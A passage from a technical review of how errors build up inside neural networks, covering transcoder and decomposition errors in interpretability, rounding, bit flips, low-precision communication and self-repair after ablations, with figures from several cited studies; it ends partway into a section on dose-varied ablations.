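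Suppose the transcoder at layer 1 always makes a feature too weak. The transcoder at layer 2 can learn to recognize the weakened feature in its input and write the missing part. If layer 1's error is passed on to layer 2, this correction removes it. If layer 2 gets a clean input instead, the feature is already at full strength, so the layer 2 transcoder writes an unnecessary correction or none, and layer 1's error stays in the residual stream. In the recursion, training has made the brackets oppose the incoming error.

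This compensation makes the original model harder to understand, because a feature at layer 2 may be there only to correct errors from the transcoder at layer 1, which the original network never has to do. End-to-end training may also make features less stable in general. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds and matched each feature with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity of the matches was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained to reproduce the local MLP output and 0.44 for those trained end to end. For cross-layer transcoders, it was 0.61 and 0.35. These end-to-end runs used single-layer or clean-input training, so errors passed between transcoders cannot explain the lower similarity.

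### Removing parts of the original weights

Bushnaq and colleagues propose adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces instead of building separate imitations of the MLPs. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. For each token, a second network estimates which pieces the model needs. VPD found about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average token needs 205 of them. The altered model leaves out the other pieces but otherwise keeps the same architecture and nonlinear functions.

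VPD increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three evaluations. The best transcoders did better in the setting they were trained for (for example, 0.23 with clean inputs and 16 active features), and Bushnaq and colleagues consider VPD's higher loss there an expected consequence of a more faithful method. They attribute VPD's similar results across evaluations to its training, which required it to keep the output the same while the supposedly unneeded pieces were partly or fully removed in many combinations. Some of these combinations resemble a model with errors passed on, and others a model with clean inputs.

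The error depends heavily on how much of each unneeded piece is kept. When these amounts were drawn at random, the loss rose by 0.13. Bushnaq and colleagues then used an optimizer to search for the most harmful combination. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. The same removable pieces can therefore produce a small error on average and a very large one in the worst case, and the bounds and the typical gains differ in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable in a decomposition.

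Even the smaller increases in loss matter for a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues convert each loss into the share of the original training compute at which the model had reached that loss. When they keep all the pieces and leave out only the small remainder that the decomposition does not capture, the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.72, which the model had reached after about 82% of its training compute. The equivalent share is 27% with random removals and 8% to 12% with only the needed pieces. The paper cites an earlier result of 10% for GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE at a single layer. The comparison is loose because it assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well.

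### Replacing more and more layers of an image model

The four-layer model is too small to show how the damage depends on depth. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced MLPs with transcoders in CLIP, which matches images with descriptions and processes the images with a 12-layer vision transformer. They trained the transcoders to reproduce the MLP outputs of the unaltered model, but tested them with errors passed on to later layers. Each test replaced the MLPs in a run of layers ending at the last one, layer 11 (counting from 0).

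With cross-layer transcoders for all tokens, the model classified the following share of images correctly:

| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65% | 80.42% |
| 10–11 | 61.20% | 80.58% |
| 7–11 | 62.08% | 80.44% |
| 3–11 | 54.84% | 75.36% |
| 0–11 | 51.12% | 68.90% |

Replacing the last five MLPs causes no loss, while replacing all twelve causes a loss of 10 to 12 percentage points. Per-layer transcoders gave similar results, with 53.89% and 70.10% when all layers were replaced, so direct writes to later layers did not prevent errors from accumulating.

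The reconstruction error at each layer does not predict this pattern. On CIFAR-100, the transcoders explained about 86% of the variance at layers 7 to 9, where they fit worst, and at least 96% at layers 0 and 11. Yet replacing layers 7 to 11 does not reduce accuracy, which drops only when the run also includes earlier layers, where the transcoders fit better. Early errors may do more harm because they pass through more layers, as in the injection experiments on DeiT-S. However, every longer run also starts earlier, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from the number of replaced layers. Replacing only layers 0 to 4 would separate the two.

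The loss of accuracy comes almost entirely from the patch tokens. When Chatzoudis and colleagues used the transcoders only for the class token, accuracy stayed at 61.74% and 80.86% even with all layers replaced. The patch tokens keep their original MLPs, so at every layer the class token can read information from them that is free of transcoder errors. Chatzoudis and colleagues also suggest that accuracy holds up because reconstructions of the class token draw on features from many layers and depend less on any one of them.

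Several differences between the two experiments could explain why these results seem to conflict with the loss increases of around 3 in the four-layer language model, where the transcoders had also received only clean inputs in training. The CLIP transcoders had 128 active features instead of 8 to 32, and their training rewarded accuracy at each MLP. Training on the final output with clean inputs allows the errors of different transcoders to cancel at the end of the network, and this cancellation could fail once the transcoders respond to one another. Classification accuracy is also a coarser measure than loss, since an error changes it only when another class becomes the best match.

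### The replacement model in *Circuit Tracing*

When the largest cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* replaces all the MLPs of the 18-layer language model, the resulting model picks the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. A small loss of agreement at each layer would be enough to explain this. If each of the 18 replacements independently left the top token unchanged 96.2% of the time, and no later error ever restored it, the two models would agree about half the time.

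Top-token agreement can also overstate or understate errors. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 40% and 39%, a tiny error can swap their order. If it gives them 90% and 2%, the replacement may lower the first to 30% and still have the same top token. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate whether the errors are large, or whether they add up or compound. Distinguishing adding up from compounding would require testing the same transcoders in all three kinds of evaluation.

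### Error terms and frozen attention

Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes the full replacement model from the local replacement model, which adds the reconstruction error back to every transcoder output and so keeps the original MLP outputs. To explain the original model's behaviour on a particular prompt, researchers use the local model rather than using the full one directly.

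In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) explain step by step how to build the local replacement model for FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images. They run the original model on one input and store the attention weights, the numbers by which normalization divides, and the difference between each MLP's output and its transcoder's output. The local replacement model uses these stored values even when its activations change, and its output on the original input is the same as the original model's.

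The remaining computation is linear in the input embeddings, the active features and the errors. The value of any later feature (before its threshold function) is therefore exactly the sum of their contributions and a constant. The contribution of an error term is the dot product

ε · g

where ε is the stored error and g the gradient of the later feature's value with respect to the residual stream just after the MLP. (In FLUX.1, a stored gate also scales ε.) An error of length 10 perpendicular to g contributes nothing, and an error of length 1 along g contributes the full length of g. A large error node in the graph is thus a large error in a direction that matters for this feature.

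The sum is exact however bad the transcoders are. Even if a transcoder always output zero, the sum would still be exact, because the error term would contain the entire MLP output. An exact match on one input therefore isn't evidence that the features explain the model. The share of the result that comes from error nodes is more informative, which is presumably why Mazur and colleagues keep all of these nodes when they prune a graph.

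A local replacement model can also go wrong as soon as someone changes an activation. Suppose an MLP outputs 2.0 on the original input and its transcoder 1.7, so the stored error is 0.3. An intervention in an earlier layer then raises the true MLP output to 3.0 and the transcoder's output to 2.2. With the stored error, the local model arrives at 2.5, and half of the true change is missing. For a small change δ in the input, the new discrepancy is about

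(J_T − J_MLP) δ

where J_T and J_MLP are the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. The stored error corrects the value of the output on one input but not its slope.

Frozen attention has the same weakness. If a head gives a token 90% of its weight on the original input, it still does so in the local model after an intervention. In the original model, the intervention might alter the query and lower that weight to 40%, making everything the head copies from the token less than half as strong. Freezing the attention weights prevents errors from spreading through changes in those weights, but it also blocks the real effects that an intervention has through them.

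A cross-layer transcoder can also make an error that doesn't show in its outputs. Suppose that in the original model, layer 2 detects A, layer 5 computes B from A, and layer 8 computes C from B. If A, B and C always occur together in the training texts, a feature at layer 2 of the transcoder can write both B and C directly. The replacement model's outputs then match the original's on all normal texts. But if an experimenter deletes B at layer 5, C disappears in the original model and remains in the replacement model, where it doesn't depend on B.

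Interventions can reveal such errors. The tool *circuit-tracer* lets users set features to any value and observe how the model's output changes. *Circuit Tracing* also compares the predicted effects of feature interventions with their effects in the original model, layer by layer. This shows where a prediction begins to fail, which the final output alone cannot show. Bushnaq and colleagues cite that work to support their view that transcoders and similar methods are not yet faithful enough to the original model's mechanisms.

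In FLUX.1, Mazur and colleagues change a feature in the transcoder of one MLP and run every other sublayer as in the original model, including 41 later blocks that their graphs do not cover. For ten of these experiments, people judged pairs of images without knowing which came from the altered model. In one comparison, steering features chosen from the graphs corrected a colour bias more often than steering the target feature alone. This is evidence that the graphs identify features that matter in the real network, but it does not test whether the contributions in the graphs have the right size, since an intervention can have the predicted kind of effect at twice or half the predicted strength.

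### Larger errors with less effect on the output

The results so far suggest that reconstruction error does not reliably predict damage. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a much simpler replacement, which keeps only the most active neurons of the original MLP, around 50 per token, and sets the rest to zero. The two replacements rank in opposite order on reconstruction error and KL divergence.

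In Gemma 3 4B, this pruning alone gave a larger reconstruction error than always predicting the average output, and its KL divergence was high. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear map to adjust the pruned output, minimizing both reconstruction error and KL divergence. The KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, although the reconstruction error remained much larger. Extra terms, such as a learned skip connection from the MLP's input, further reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence. The pattern held in other models too.

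They infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct has no bearing on the model's behaviour. But part of the difference may come from training. The linear map was trained to lower the KL divergence directly, while transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction. Such a map can move errors from directions that later layers use into directions that they ignore, even if the neurons it starts from are no better than transcoder features. This would still confirm that reconstruction error does not always track KL divergence, but it would be weaker evidence that neurons are the better units.

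VPD's training does not reward accurate activations inside the network. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition that reproduced every activation perfectly would also reproduce interference from superposition, which is irrelevant to the model's performance. When they added an objective for accurate activations, the mean squared error inside the network fell only from 0.41 to 0.33.

The ranking is mixed on a third measure, the replacement score of an attribution graph, which estimates how much of the path from input to output runs through features rather than error nodes. For 10 to 100 active features per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the pruned neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of active features did not. A method may therefore leave large error nodes in a graph and still predict the original model's next token well.

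Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians, which bear directly on how errors compound. In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the pruned MLP matched the original MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did, even without the trained linear map. Most of the transcoder's agreement came from features that closely correspond to single neurons. These features make up over half of the active features in late layers of many transcoders. The remaining features matched the MLP's Jacobian poorly and varied more from one training run to the next.

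In the recursion, a poor reconstruction on clean inputs makes εₖ large, while a wrong Jacobian changes how the transcoder responds to errors from earlier layers. A pruned MLP may add more new error than a transcoder but respond to incoming errors more like the original MLP. Training on clean activations penalizes only εₖ, so two transcoders with the same reconstruction error can behave very differently when they receive errors from earlier layers.

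## Rounding, quantization and hardware faults

Rounding errors are easier to study than reconstruction errors. A transcoder's error depends on what the transcoder failed to learn, and researchers cannot set its size. Rounding happens at nearly every operation in a network, and the number format limits each error to 0.4% of the value in bfloat16 and 0.05% in float16, the two common 16-bit formats. In 32-bit arithmetic the limit is 0.000006%. Researchers can compare a run with a nearly exact 64-bit run of the same model on the same text, as Budzinskiy and colleagues did with GPT-2 XL. Researchers can also enlarge the errors without changing the model by rounding more coarsely, down to 4 bits. A hardware fault that flips a single bit is even simpler, because it causes one error in one place.

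### Tiny changes to the input

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, added a vector of length ε to the input embedding of Llama-3.1-8B or GPT-OSS-20B and measured the gain from there to the final hidden state. They worked mainly in 32-bit arithmetic and repeated one test in bfloat16 and 64-bit arithmetic. Most of the vectors they added pointed along singular directions of the Jacobian from the embedding to the final hidden state. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the Jacobian's singular values range from 615 to almost zero.

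The results fall into three regimes:

- In the constant regime, with ε below about 10⁻¹⁰, the final hidden state does not change by a single bit.
- In the chaotic regime, just above this threshold, the hidden state jumps irregularly, and the gain can exceed a million even along directions with tiny singular values.
- In the signal-dominated regime, which includes ε = 0.1, the gain broadly follows the singular values.

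The team also tracked the gain from layer to layer. At ε = 0.1, directions with large singular values kept a larger gain than the others. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the gains for singular directions, single coordinates and a random direction all followed similar curves and became very large in the later layers. Islam and colleagues describe an avalanche in the early layers, where a tiny difference either disappears completely or starts to grow fast. A difference that survives the early layers keeps growing after them.

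Much of the apparent growth comes from dividing the output difference by a tiny ε. In sweeps with very small steps, most steps changed nothing and a few caused a jump. Over whole sweeps, Llama's hidden state moved by at most 0.0001 on harmful requests and 0.015 on general-knowledge questions. Once a change alters the last bit of one number, later operations round differently, and the two runs end up differing by about as much as two sets of rounding errors. If that difference is 0.0001, the gain is 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁷ and a million for ε = 10⁻¹⁰, even though the output difference is the same. The distilled Qwen model in *Chaos in reason* showed a similar minimum difference between runs in 16-bit arithmetic.

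Averaging supports this reading. A single measurement along the top singular direction gave a gain above 900. Islam and colleagues then averaged the outputs of many runs, each with an extra random change of about 10⁻⁹. The estimate fell to about 600 with 10 runs and settled there with 100, close to the singular value of 615. Rounding noise therefore averages out, leaving the gain that the Jacobian predicts. This gain is absolute, so part of it may reflect the rapid growth of the residual stream in Llama models.

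Rounding noise can change the predicted token if two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie and varied the embedding on a grid with steps of 10⁻¹⁰. The predicted token differed between about 16% of neighbouring pairs of grid points, forming hundreds of separate patches. On ordinary prompts, the top token scored on average 0.5 to 1.0 higher than the next, a gap probably far too large for such small changes to overturn.

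### How finite precision creates a threshold

Rounding alone can produce a threshold like the one at 10⁻¹⁰, regardless of the network's weights. An embedding might have 4,096 entries, most of them around 0.01. Near 0.01, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, and rounding removes any change smaller than half that gap. Adding a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰ spread evenly over all entries changes each by 1.6 × 10⁻¹², about 300 times less than half the gap. But 32-bit numbers are more closely spaced near zero. At 0.00001 the gap is only 9.1 × 10⁻¹³, so the addition can still change a few very small entries. If there are none, the runs with and without the added vector are identical from the start.

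Later operations can erase a change that survives this step. Adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a difference of 10⁻⁹ in a sublayer's output usually disappears when the model adds that output to a residual stream entry of about that size.

This also explains why the direction of the change hardly matters. A change along any direction that spreads over many entries moves each entry by a similar amount, whatever the direction's singular value. Islam and colleagues searched each of the 4,096 singular directions for the largest change that left the output identical. The size of that change averaged 9.0 × 10⁻¹¹ across directions, with a standard deviation of 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹, although the singular values differed by many orders of magnitude.

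The constant regime therefore differs from the plateaus in the interpolation experiments. Those plateaus covered errors of more than half the activation's length, and the output still moved a little inside them, whereas in the constant regime it does not move at all. Going from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic should also shrink the constant regime by a factor of about 500 million, because the gaps between numbers shrink by that much, while a plateau that comes from the function the MLPs compute should keep its width. Islam and colleagues did find the transitions at much smaller ε in 64-bit arithmetic and at larger ε in bfloat16.

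### One flipped bit

High-energy particles and decaying silicon occasionally flip a bit in a processor or its memory. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) built a tool that flips a chosen bit of a weight or an activation while a language model runs. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Gemma-7B on 13 benchmarks. Single flips at random places lowered the average accuracy of the three models by up to 4.3 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.0 points on tasks with longer answers.

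To compare layers, they kept the submodule and the bit position fixed and moved the flip from layer to layer. The model had already processed the rest of the prompt correctly, and the flip hit an activation while it processed the last token before its answer. For Phi, which has 32 layers, the results on ARC, a set of school science questions, were:

| Layer of the flip | Accuracy | Loss in points |
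|---|---|---|
| No flip | 85.20% | – |
| 1–29 | 81.26–82.21% | 3.0–3.9 |
| 30–32 | 80.16–80.39% | 4.8–5.0 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that transformer layers correct errors, and that the last three or four layers are more vulnerable because too few layers follow them. The direction of the effect fits the plateau experiments, in which an error needed several layers to fade. But the correction is far from complete, since a flip in an early layer still reduces accuracy by 60–80% as much as one near the end. The experiment also measured only answers, not the size of the errors inside the model. An early error may keep its full size and matter less because the residual stream grows. The stored keys and values of the earlier tokens were also correct, so later attention layers could still read them.

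The position of the flipped bit matters more than the layer. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. In float16, flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the number by at most 0.1%, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Phi's accuracy was 62.8% after flips of the highest exponent bit and between 80.5% and 92.9% after flips of other bits. Its accuracy without any flips was 84.0%, which is below the upper end of that range, so the figures are quite noisy.

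The models recovered best with quantized integers, followed by float16, 32-bit floats and bfloat16. The exponent takes up 8 of 16 bits in bfloat16, 5 of 16 in float16 and 8 of 32 in 32-bit floats, so a random flip is most likely to hit the exponent in bfloat16. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, and a flip can change it by at most half its range.

Huang and colleagues also compared submodules within the last layer. Flips did the least damage in the MLP's expanding projection, which turns the stream into a longer vector. They did the most in the contracting projection, which writes the result back to the stream, and lowered BoolQ accuracy by 7 to 10 points there, depending on the model. Normalization and the projections that compute queries, keys and values were in between. Using checksums to protect only the submodules that keep or reduce the vector's length, which account for about 31% of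 the matrix work, recovered 80–90% of the lost accuracy.

They attribute the difference to size, since the expanding projection spreads an error over more numbers and the contracting projection concentrates it. Position may also matter, because an error in the expanding projection passes through the MLP's gates, many of which are nearly closed, whereas an error in the contracting projection goes straight into the residual stream. Comparing MLPs with different widths but the same gates would separate the two explanations.

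A layer's depth alone does not predict how much damage a bit flip does there either. When flips hit the stored keys and values in Phi, accuracy on ARC was 82.5% if they hit layer 8 and 73.3% if they hit layer 9. If the damage depended mainly on how many layers remained, neighbouring layers would differ less.

### Errors from 4-bit communication

Engineers often split a large model's matrices across several graphics processors (GPUs), which must add up their partial outputs after each attention and MLP block. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, propose sending these partial outputs in 4 bits instead of 16. This adds a new error to the residual stream at every block, or 56 errors in the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B. The errors follow the recursion from the first section, but with each block's exact response instead of its Jacobian approximation.

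The GPUs can work out each fresh error from the sum they receive, without further communication. ECHO keeps running averages of these errors and subtracts them at the following blocks, so each error leaves the stream after about two blocks. If no single error is larger than q, the fresh errors remaining in the stream add up to at most about 2.1q, whereas without the correction they could reach 56q in Qwen3-0.6B. The 2.1q bound holds for any sequence of errors, even one an adversary chooses, but it assumes the correction runs at full strength and leaves out how the blocks respond to the errors.

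Bounding the error at the output requires two further assumptions. One is that each rounding error is random, with an average of zero and no preferred direction. The other, called bounded reinforcement, concerns the network. Let σₖ² be the mean squared entry of the residual stream before block k, and let v be the error that an earlier rounding has caused there. On average over the random roundings, the squared error must satisfy

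‖(I + Jₖ)v‖² ≤ (1 + aₖ) · (σₖ₊₁² / σₖ²) · ‖v‖²

where the allowances aₖ add up to at most a constant Λ at any depth. In other words, the error may grow as fast as the stream, and a little faster at some blocks. If the allowances add up to 0.5, the squared relative error of any one rounding can rise by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65, over the whole network.

Even without the correction, the relative error then grows slowly. Suppose the squared length of the stream is proportional to the number of blocks, every rounding error has the same absolute size, and all allowances are zero. The error from block k then contributes 1/k as much to the squared relative error at the output as the error from block 1. These contributions add up to 4.6 times that of block 1 after 56 blocks and 5.7 times after 160, so the relative error rises only from 2.1 to 2.4 times that of a single rounding. With the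 correction, most of each error disappears early, and only the blocks' responses to the small remainder build up. Their contributions shrink roughly as 1/k², so their sum has a finite limit. On average, the squared relative error at the output therefore stays below a fixed multiple of the square of a single rounding error, regardless of depth.

Xie and colleagues show that the assumption about the network is necessary by constructing a network that violates it, in which even random errors grow quickly. Each block multiplies the error's component along one fixed direction by 1 + 1/σₖ. With σₖ = √k, these factors are the same as in the worst-case bound for a stream that grows like the square root of depth. Over 95 blocks they multiply the component by about 5 million. In 4,096 dimensions only 1/64 of a random error lies along that direction, but the error still grows about 80,000-fold.

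For trained transformers, Xie and colleagues support the assumption with Budzinskiy and colleagues' GPT-2 measurements and Patrawala and colleagues' (2025) finding that consecutive layers tend to cancel each other's contributions. This evidence makes the assumption plausible but does not give a value for Λ. The bound also covers only the linear part of the error. The nonlinear remainder can grow with the square root of the number of blocks, so it is negligible only while the total error is small.

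The correction helps in practice. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, changed as follows on Wikipedia text:

| Communication | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 6.07 | 9.70 |
| 4-bit without correction | 6.73 | 10.45 |
| 4-bit with correction | 6.36 | 9.80 |

The correction reduces the added loss from 0.10 to 0.05 in Llama and from 0.07 to 0.01 in Qwen. Subtracting old errors would not help if later layers removed them on their own, so at least part of each error must persist. These runs applied the correction at 75% strength because full strength overcorrects when the error changes from block to block. At 75%, some error remains and grows slowly.

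The correction's design suggests that the random-error assumption does not hold exactly. It uses two running averages, and the one with the longer memory is meant to capture the part of the error that stays similar from block to block, which purely random errors would not have. Replacing the two averages with a single one raised Llama's perplexity from 6.36 to 6.51.

Sending partial outputs in 4 bits lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 49.8% to 46.2%. Using 8 bits for the first half of the layers restored the full score. Xie and colleagues argue that an early error reaches more layers and so has more chances to change a token in a long answer. This fits the findings on vision transformers, but showing that early errors do more harm than late ones would require a run with 8 bits in the last half instead.

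### How the required precision depends on depth

Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, measured how the effect of small errors changes with the number of layers. The experiments added independent random noise to every weight matrix and to every activation that enters a matrix multiplication. The noise had a size of η relative to the typical entry, so η = 0.01 means 1% noise everywhere. The amplification G is the relative error of the output per unit of η. Tarawneh mostly measured the output error through the KL divergence, which ignores changes that do not affect the prediction:

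G = √(2 · KL) / η

for small η. GPT-2 small has G = 7.3, so 1% noise causes a KL divergence of 0.0026.

Because the noise sources are independent, their squared effects add up. If a residual network multiplies each layer's output by a factor s before adding it to the stream, each layer contributes in proportion to s², and with D layers

G² = G₀² + κs²D

where G₀² comes from the input and output layers and κ depends on the architecture. The formula assumes that a relative error keeps roughly the same size on its way to the output. With a fixed s, G² grows in proportion to depth, and G itself grows at most like √D. With s proportional to 1/√D, the growth stops.

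The measured change in G matches this for MLPs, but not always for other networks:

| Network | Layers | Change in G when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| MLP without skip paths | 4–24 | +46% |
| Residual MLP, fixed s | 8–64 | +22% |
| Residual MLP, s = 1/√D | 8–64 | −4% |
| Pre-norm vision transformer | 2–32 | −4% |
| Pre-norm vision transformer, s = 1/√D | 2–32 | −8% |
| GPT-2 | 12–48 | −33% |

The two kinds of residual MLP have the same design at 8 layers, so the difference between them comes from the scaling, not the skip path. Pre-norm has a similar effect to the scaling, without an explicit factor. Each layer writes an output of roughly constant size into a growing stream, so layer l contributes about 1/l to G². These contributions form the same slowly growing sum as in the uncorrected case in *ECHO*. The transformers did better than this predicts because their amplification decreased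 slightly with depth. Tarawneh attributes the decrease to training, which moves these networks towards mild damping.

The GPT-2 figures show that G predicts how much noise each model tolerates, but they don't isolate the effect of depth, because the deeper models are also wider, with 768 dimensions in the smallest and 1,600 in the largest. Next-token accuracy fell by half at 15% noise in GPT-2 small and at 30% in GPT-2 XL, and in each of the four models this noise level was close to 1/G. In the image classifiers that Tarawneh trained, accuracy fell halfway to chance at a noise level of about 1.45/G, with a spread of 14%.

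The Pythia models differ widely. Pythia-410M, whose loss rose so sharply under direction errors, has a G of 29.7, while GPT-2 medium, which has the same number of layers and the same width, has a G of 5.5. A small error of the same relative size therefore causes about 29 times as much KL divergence in Pythia-410M, so the damage in that experiment may be unusually high. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, G depended on the noise level even between 0.2% and 1% noise, so their response is not linear at these sizes and the formula does not apply.

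Tarawneh also tested whether new errors cancel old ones, as Chen and colleagues (2026) had reported for quantized language models. In the MLPs and convolutional networks tested, the average cancellation was close to zero, and where it was not, the errors mostly reinforced each other. The test did not include language models, so the findings do not directly contradict each other. In plain MLPs, inherited errors grew by 1–5% per layer, but after training with noise they shrank by 2–4% per layer.

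But such training helped less in deeper networks. It roughly doubled the noise that shallow networks could tolerate and made no difference in plain MLPs with 24 layers. It still reduced G by about the same factor at every depth, so the deeper networks must have failed at large errors, where G no longer describes the response.

### What carries over to reconstruction errors

Reconstruction errors are far too large to fall in the constant or chaotic regimes. When transcoders in CLIP explain 86% of the variance of an MLP's output, the error is about 37% as large as the varying part of that output. When they explain 96%, it is still 20% as large. Islam and colleagues found that the gain already depended on direction at ε = 0.1, and the same should be true for reconstruction errors. The huge gains at ε near 10⁻¹⁰ are therefore no reason to expect replacement models to fail.

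The depth laws are more relevant, but errors of 20–37% are near the limit of their range. GPT-2 models lost half their accuracy at 15–30% noise. The comparison is loose because Tarawneh's noise affected every weight matrix and activation, while transcoders replace only MLP outputs. Still, G measured at 1% noise may not predict the damage from errors this large. Plain MLPs collapsed faster with depth than their amplification predicted, and Tarawneh suggests that effects missing from the linear formula are the cause.

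The direction of the error is a greater problem. Quantization errors in some of Tarawneh's image classifiers did as much damage as random noise about 1.6 times as large, which is similar to the gap Gurnee found for SAE errors. Because SAE errors are partly predictable from the activation, they have preferred directions and violate the random-error assumption behind the depth-independent bound. If transcoders at many layers miss the same directions, their errors can add up in proportion to depth, even in a network that satisfies bounded reinforcement.

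The bound on accumulated fresh errors in *ECHO* does not assume that the errors are random, so in principle it would cover transcoders too. But the paper's correction needs the exact error at each layer, and for a transcoder that means running the original MLP. Anyone who runs the MLP can restore the missing part immediately, as the local replacement model does.

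## Ablations of heads and layers, and self-repair

An ablation replaces the output of a model component, such as an attention head or a whole layer, to see what depends on it. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output, and resample ablation with the component's output on another text. The resulting error is usually much larger than a rounding error, and it lies in the directions that the component writes. Later parts of the model often make up for some of the error's effect, which researchers call self-repair.

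### Direct and total effect

Logits are a model's scores for the possible next tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities. The direct effect of an ablation is the change it causes in a logit through the skip path alone, with all other components' outputs held fixed. The total effect also includes changes that pass through later components. If the responses are linear, the term I in the first section's expansion of the matrix product gives the direct effect, and the whole sum gives the total effect.

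Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct token. An experimenter removes the head, and the logit falls by only 1.2. The direct effect is −2.0 and the total effect −1.2, so later parts of the model made up 0.8. At least two mechanisms would produce these numbers. A later component may always write against the head, cancelling 40% of whatever it adds, so that its opposition disappears with the head. Or a backup component may do nothing in the intact model and add 0.8 when the head is missing. The combined contribution to the logit would be:

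| Later component | Intact model | Head removed | Head's output doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels 40% of the head's output | 1.2 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Adds 0.8 only if the head is missing | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

Removing the head lowers the logit by 1.2 in both rows, so ablation alone can't distinguish them. Doubling the head's output does, because it raises the logit by 1.2 in the first row and by 2.0 in the second. If a faulty reconstruction adds an error along the direction of the head's output, a component that always opposes the head would shrink that error too, but a backup would not.

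### Compensation by later layers

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its outputs on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because an ablation might also disrupt later layers.

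In one example, ablating the attention at layer 18 made the attention at layer 20 add more to the top token's logit than before. The other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers also compensated. In the intact model they often lower the top token's logit, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted this token was ablated. The attention layers' share of the compensation shrank with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the MLPs.

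Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers, where they were strongest. Ablating a head with a direct effect of 2.0 would then lower the logit by only about 0.6. Ablating early layers had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because their outputs matter mainly as input for later layers.

An earlier study of GPT-2 small suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still compensates, so dropout can't be the only cause.

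### Normalization and single neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using general text instead of factual prompts. Most measurements used the 2% of tokens on which a head had its largest direct effect. Self-repair partly offset the removal of many heads in the later layers, including heads in the last layer of Pythia models, which have no attention or MLP layer after them.

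The final normalization causes this last kind of repair. It divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points partly along the stream, so removing it shortens the stream, S falls to S′, and all logits grow by the factor S/S′. The change in the correct token's logit is then

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × the head's direct contribution

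if no other component changes. Suppose the logit is 20, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit falls by only 0.11, so normalization has made up 78% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough indication, since they had to cap the percentages for single tokens between 0 and 100.

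However, this repair does little to restore the prediction. If the second most likely token has a logit of 18 and the head did not affect it, the gap between the two tokens was 2.00 before the ablation. After the ablation, the gap is 1.50 without rescaling and 1.53 with it. Probabilities depend on gaps between logits, and rescaling restores only 6% of the lost gap. A logit can therefore recover without the error in the activation shrinking.

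The rest of the repair came from later attention heads and MLPs. In the last MLP layer, a few neurons often accounted for much of it. For one head in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, as the late MLP layers did in Chinchilla. The most helpful neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens.

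The amount of repair also varied widely between tokens. Sometimes later components overcorrected, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads, the direct effect on a token was almost useless for predicting the total effect. An average of 70% or 30% therefore doesn't predict what happens to a particular error on a particular text.

In GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0) normally lowers the logits of tokens that earlier components promote. If an ablation stops those components from promoting a token, the head no longer suppresses it, which offsets part of the ablation's effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in one setting to this mechanism and reports evidence that other mechanisms also contribute.

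### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that in most self-repair, later components already respond to a component in the intact model, and ablating it only reveals that response. To test this, they varied a component's signal in steps instead of deleting it.

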